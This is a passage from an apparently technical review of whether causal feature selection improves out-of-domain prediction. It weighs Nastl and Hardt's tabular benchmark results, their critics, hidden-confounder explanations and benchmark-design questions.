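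In the diabetes task, the four causal features are education, sex, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Another 13 are arguably causal, including body mass index, income, diet and exercise. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, and people often change their diet after a diagnosis. The six downstream features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, the time since the last cholesterol test, stroke, heart disease and health insurance. The person's state and the survey year fit none of these groups.

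This strict causal set leaves out some of the causal parents that the theory requires, such as body weight in the diabetes task. In the intensive care task, it consists of age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, with no measure of how ill the patient is. Nastl and Hardt added the wider set because they recognised that their strict rule could exclude real causes. Results for the strict set show what happens when a designer keeps only the causes that hardly anyone would dispute.

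They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed to withstand distribution shift. They tried each method with 50 combinations of settings and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.

### The results

Models that used every feature had the highest in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy in all 16 tasks, though some of these results were ties within the error bars. The feature sets all scored within about one percentage point of one another in the diabetes task, while more than ten points separated the best from the worst in the income task.

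The wider set also matched or beat the strict set in all 16 tasks. In 7 of them, models trained on only the strict set did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone. Such a model has too little information to predict well in any domain, even if its features are stable.

Causal features also rarely had an advantage in the *shift gap*, which is out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy. In 7 tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with the strict set. The strict set had the smaller drop only for deaths after intensive care, where its models predicted that everyone would survive. The wider set and the full set had indistinguishable shift gaps in 15 of 16 tasks, so leaving out the remaining features made accuracy almost no more stable.

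A shift gap can come from a change in how common the target is, so even a large gap isn't necessarily evidence of a shortcut. Suppose 13% of people in the training domain have diabetes and 17% in the new one. A model that always predicts "no" drops from 87% to 83% accuracy without using any feature. Models trained on the strict set were often close to this, so some of their drops probably have the same cause.

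Five tasks had downstream features. Models trained on these features alone did no better in-domain than always predicting the more common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely poorly out-of-domain. But adding the downstream features to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

A feature that doesn't improve accuracy on its own can improve it when combined with others, because accuracy depends only on the final yes-or-no prediction. If high blood pressure raises someone's risk of diabetes from 5% to 15%, the best prediction is still "no". But if their other features already put the risk at 40%, the same evidence can change the prediction to "yes". Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, and their findings held.

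Some downstream relationships in these tasks are also stable almost by definition. For example, one feature in the unemployment task is whether the person worked last week. Anyone who did is not unemployed, whatever their education, so this relationship can't reverse in the new domain. The relationship between a laboratory test and the outcome could reverse if hospitals order the test for different reasons.

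### Checking the sorting

The sorting relied on judgement, so another expert might have grouped some features differently. Nastl and Hardt trained about 468,000 more models, most of them to check whether this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the wider set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. In 13 of those tasks, no random subset significantly beat the full set.

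The exception was a task that uses data from the learning tool ASSISTments to predict whether a student answers an online exercise correctly on the first attempt. Every feature subset that beat the full set left out the skill that the exercise tests, such as rounding. The mix of skills differs considerably between the training schools and the new ones.

Here, deleting a feature improved out-of-domain accuracy even though the feature is a cause. The skill obviously affects whether a student gets the answer right, and Nastl and Hardt consider it one of the clearest causal features in the study. They don't explain why deleting it helped. The models may have learned too little about skills that were rare in the training schools, in which case the guarantee for causal parents would not apply.

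Nastl and Hardt also removed non-causal features one at a time. In the income task, out-of-domain accuracy fell significantly when they removed marital status, insurance through an employer or the survey year. It also fell significantly in the blood pressure task without the person's state of residence, and in a sepsis task without the hospital. They suggest that most of these features carry information about a person's economic and social circumstances, which the other inputs describe incompletely.

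### Causal algorithms on the same tasks

Invariant causal prediction uses an algorithm instead of human judgment to select causal features. It looks for features whose relationship to the target is the same in every domain. It was feasible in six tasks. In four of them it rejected every subset of features, and in the voting task it found no causes. For unemployment it returned the person's relationship to the head of the household and whether they had worked last week, but the second is an effect of unemployment.

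The graph-building PC algorithm returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks. A version that allows for hidden variables returned one cause in one task. For diabetes, both returned high blood pressure as the only cause, although Nastl and Hardt had classified it as an effect. In a smaller trial on 1,000 people, another algorithm returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. None of the sets these algorithms selected predicted better than the wider set or the full one.

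The four rejections by invariant causal prediction are the most informative of these results because they suggest that a condition of the worst-case guarantee fails in those tasks. If the recorded features had included all the causal parents, and the target had responded to them in the same way in every domain, a valid test would probably have accepted the set of parents. The failure may still be small, because a test can detect tiny differences between domains with samples this large. There may also be no failure, because a test that assumes the wrong form of relationship can reject a stable set.

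Nastl and Hardt also tried invariant risk minimisation and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None beat ordinary models trained on the wider set, and most performed between ordinary models trained on the strict set and those trained on the wider one. This comparison is less decisive than the one between feature sets, because choosing settings by in-domain accuracy can make an invariance penalty ineffective, as happened with the coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider that a fault of the methods, because they regard an algorithm as incomplete without a strategy for choosing its settings.

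### Why more features might be enough

Nastl and Hardt question whether the theorem's assumptions are realistic for data like these, not the theorem itself. They point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. A model trained on class size in one state could therefore fail in the other, even though class size is a cause of those outcomes.

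They also offer a reason why using every feature may work. If each domain is a reweighted version of the same population, the rule that makes the fewest errors in one domain also makes the fewest in the others, so the designer should try to approximate that rule. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, because P(Y | features) is then the same in every domain. It can fail if the weights also depend on the target. When two clinics have different disease rates, as in the earlier example, the best prediction for patients with the same symptom can be "yes" in one clinic and "no" in the other.

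### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the causal features in Nastl and Hardt's study were not the stable ones. They looked at three of the tasks in which using every feature helped most (income, voting and public health insurance). Nastl and Hardt had published a score for each feature's *concept shift*, a change between domains in how the target relates to the features. Many of the highest scores belonged to features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while many non-causal features hardly shifted.

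Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden confounders were at work, and that a model with every feature naturally does better when the other features are stable. They illustrate this with a simulation:

Y = aX + s × (b₁R₁ + b₂R₂ + …) + noise

X is the causal feature, and the R features are meant to be non-causal. In training, s was 1. The model that used every feature performed best when s was also 1 in testing, but the model that used only X performed best when s was −1.

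The equation also gives the point at which the result reverses. Suppose X is independent of the R features, the noise has variance 1, and the weighted sum in brackets has variance V. With plenty of training data, the mean squared errors are:

- every feature: 1 + (1 − s)² × V
- only X: 1 + s² × V

The two errors are equal at s = 0.5, so dropping the R features reduces the error only if their relationship with the target loses more than half its strength. If V = 1 and s = −1, the error is 5 with every feature and 2 with only X.

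The simulation is a weaker defence of causal features than it seems, because the R features help produce Y in the equation, so they are causes too if the equation describes how the data arise. They are harmful because their effect changes, and a change in a, the effect of X, would harm the model with only X in the same way. The simulation shows the value of features with stable effects, whether or not they are causes.

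A high published score for race or place of birth doesn't prove that the feature was mislabeled or that there is a hidden confounder. Invariance concerns the target's distribution given all of its parents together, but a score for one feature presumably describes that feature's own relationship to the target, which can change even when the causal process doesn't. In the earlier example where Y is X plus Z plus noise, the best weight for predicting Y from X alone is 1.5 when X and Z are correlated and 1 when they are independent, although the effects of X and Z on Y are the same in both cases.

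The scale of the scores is another problem. The blood pressure task has an overall concept shift score of 0.04, yet the scale for its individual features runs to 60,000. Comparing features within a task may still be reasonable, but readers can't tell from the scores whether a shift is large enough to matter for prediction.

Instability among the causal features could explain why they brought no advantage out-of-domain. They also did worse in-domain, where instability can't be the cause because nothing shifts. A simpler explanation for that result is that the strict set leaves out most of the available information.

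### Hidden confounders that shift

In 2026, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues proposed in *When Shifts Happen* that hidden confounders cause the whole pattern. If a hidden variable U affects both the features and the target, and its distribution differs between domains, the relationship between the recorded causes and the target differs too. Non-causal features can then help by acting as proxies for U. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps, and the person's state could act as a proxy for those policies.

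In the earlier example, a hidden Z affects both X and Y, and W is a close proxy for Z that neither affects Y nor results from it. The table lists the mean squared error after the average of Z has moved by t, which shows how much a proxy can help.

| Model | Formula | No shift | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True causal weight: X | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Ordinary regression on X: 1.5X | 1.5 + 0.25t² | 1.50 | 2.50 |
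| Ordinary regression on X and W: 1.08X + 0.83W | 1.08 + 0.007t² | 1.08 | 1.11 |

With W, the model can adjust its prediction for most of the change in Z, but only while the relationship between W and Z stays the same. If W moves by 2 while Z doesn't change, the third model's error rises to 3.86, and the designer would have done better to leave W out.

Some of the benchmark's tasks contain a shift of this kind because of how they were built. In the blood pressure task, the training and new domains differ in body weight. Excess weight raises blood pressure and the risk of diabetes, one of the five causal features, but weight is not among the inputs. In the unemployment task, the domains differ in education, which affects both occupation and the chance of being unemployed but is also not an input. In both tasks, the relationship between the recorded causes and the target can easily change between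 domains.

#### The decomposition

Abbavaram and colleagues support their explanation with information theory. The *mutual information* I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if the two are independent. I(A; B | C) is the same quantity among cases with the same value of C, averaged over C. Let Φ be the representation that a model computes from its inputs, Ŷ its prediction and E the domain. Their decomposition, with the terms regrouped, is:

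I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ)] + ½[I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y)]

The first term is the information the representation contains about the target within a domain. The second is the information in the representation that the final prediction does not use. The first bracket compares how much the target differs between domains overall with how much it differs between domains among cases that have the same representation. The second bracket makes the same comparison with the target and representation swapped.

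They then state that both brackets disappear when a hidden confounder shifts and the features either all cause the target or all result from it. That would leave only the first two terms, so a designer should learn relationships specific to each domain instead of looking for one that holds in all of them. They also prove that an informative proxy raises the first term and lowers concept shift, I(Y; E | Φ).

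The claim that the brackets disappear is not true in general. The two brackets are always equal, whatever the causal graph. When the features cause the target, the argument for the claim requires the first bracket to be at least zero and the second to be at most zero, so both must be zero. But suppose a hidden factor sets X to 0 for every patient in one hospital and to 1 for every patient in another of the same size, and Y always equals X. Nothing varies within each hospital, so the first term is zero. Yet a model that predicts Y = X is right for everyone, and its prediction carries one bit of information about the target, all of which comes from the brackets.

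This doesn't undermine the idea that proxies help, because the example with Z and W supports it without the theorem. But the theorem can't establish that models should always learn domain-specific relationships. In a completely new domain, a designer usually has no labels to learn them from.

#### The accuracy figures

Abbavaram and colleagues also trained models on several of the benchmark's tasks, using the same sorting of features. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Risk extrapolation penalises differences in loss between training domains.

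| Method | In-domain: strict | In-domain: wider | In-domain: all | Out-of-domain: strict | Out-of-domain: wider | Out-of-domain: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.24 | 84.84 | 85.22 | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 80.51 | 81.93 | 83.64 | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 80.92 | 83.76 | 78.40 | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.91 | 68.22 | 71.17 | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
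| Risk extrapolation | 54.39 | 62.32 | 59.74 | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

With boosted trees, moving from the strict set to all features adds 4.0 points in-domain and 7.1 points out-of-domain. More than half of the out-of-domain gain is therefore about what one would expect without a shift. Either hidden confounding or a change in how common the target is could account for the remaining 3 points. With the ordinary neural network, the gains are 3.1 and 3.6 points, so only 0.5 points are left for a shift to explain.

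Adding the arguably causal features gives nearly all of the benefit. For boosted trees, using the full set instead of the wider one adds only 0.3 points out-of-domain, and three of the five methods did slightly better with the wider set. These averages come from randomly chosen settings rather than tuned ones, so differences of half a point mean little. Even so, a designer who removes only clearly non-causal features appears to lose far less performance than one who keeps only features that are certainly causal.

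The learning algorithm mattered more than the choice between these two larger sets, which never changed a method's out-of-domain accuracy by more than 2 points. Trained on all the features, boosted trees scored 3.7 points higher out-of-domain than the neural network and 13.9 points higher than risk extrapolation. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, argue that boosted trees handle hidden confounding well because they implicitly divide the data into suitable domains as they learn. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026), however, observe in *Boosted Control Functions* that modern prediction methods often perform poorly under distribution shift, particularly when confounders are hidden.

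### Are the shifts strong enough to punish shortcuts?

A model that relies on a shortcut can score well on a benchmark if the shortcut still works in the test domains. With the coloured digits, ordinary training fails only in the domain that reverses the correlation between colour and label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that a large gap remained between the worst and the typical result after adding a fourth domain where colour matched the label 70% of the time. The gap was much smaller when the match was 20%, which meant that training could include a reversal.

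An average over domains can hide a model's reliance on colour. A model that uses only colour scores 90%, 80% and 10% in the three original domains, for an average of 60%. A model that uses only shape can score 75% in each. If colour matched the label 70% of the time in the third domain, the colour model would average 80% and score higher than the shape model, although neither model had changed.

Machlanski and colleagues cite later work by Olawale Salaudeen and others that turns this into a condition for benchmarks, requiring that the spurious correlation reverse. A smaller shift may weaken the shortcut without removing its advantage. The simple models also break even only after a large shift. In the earlier example with a downstream variable, that variable's response to the target had to fall by about two thirds before the causal model did better.

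Nastl and Hardt's simulations support this condition. They generated data with causal, downstream and merely correlated features, then shifted one part of the system at a time by increasing amounts. Using every feature was best in nearly all cases. Using causal features alone was better only when the shift was strong and confined to the downstream features.

Few of the survey tasks seem likely to contain such a reversal. In the income task, for example, one downstream feature is enrolment in a government health plan for people with low incomes, which indicates a low income in New England for much the same reason as elsewhere. But the benchmark does include severe shifts. In two of the five tasks with downstream features, models that used only those features did extremely poorly in the new domain, although the same features helped when the model also had the causes.

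These tasks are a poor test of the worst-case theorem, because a benchmark without severe shifts can't confirm or refute it, but they are a better guide for a designer who wants to use a survey-based model in another region or population. Testing only on datasets where correlations reverse would introduce the opposite bias, because it would favor causal features without showing that such reversals are common. Nastl and Hardt argue that it is now up to supporters of causal methods to produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed.

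### Real data on which causal methods won

Some recent studies report such successes, though none clearly supports deleting every non-causal variable. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) describes a neural network that tries to separate the causal parts of a graph from the spurious ones. The graphs represent the structure of molecules in chemical reactions. The network had the best out-of-domain performance in 6 of 10 cases and the second best in 2. The table shows one of those 6 cases, where the domains differed in the total number of atoms. The scores are root mean squared errors, so lower is better. Coral is a non-causal method that aligns the statistics of features across domains.

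| Method | In-domain error | Out-of-domain error |
|---|---|---|
| Causal method | 4.41 | 5.53 |
| Coral | 4.10 | 5.74 |

The causal method's error is 7.6% higher in-domain and 3.7% lower out-of-domain, which is the trade-off the theory describes. It is not an especially favourable one, because the causal method's overall squared error is lower only if more than about 53% of future cases come from the new domain.

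*CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features from existing ones. Its tests included American census data with shifts from California to Texas and Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. The method kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its in-domain performance. In two of the three shifts, a competing method that built features from correlations did worse in the new domain than a model with the raw features.

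The result is evidence against building features from correlations alone. It doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, because CAFE treats the causal graph as a soft preference and doesn't restrict the model to causes. The share of performance a model keeps is also a poor measure of its quality, because a model that always gives the same answer can keep all of it if the target is equally common in both domains.

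Nastl and Hardt suggest two settings where causal methods may be useful. One is predicting which pneumonia patients would survive at home, where they would not get the same care as the patients in the training data. The other involves intensive care records. In 2019, Nestor and others trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models that grouped different recordings of the same physiological measure remained surprisingly accurate.

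Grouping the measurements made the inputs less dependent on the hospital's software without removing the symptoms and test results that a causal selection might have excluded. Nastl and Hardt count the case as support for causal modelling only if the clinical groups reflect causal relationships. An equally good explanation is that the groups kept each input's meaning the same when its database label changed.
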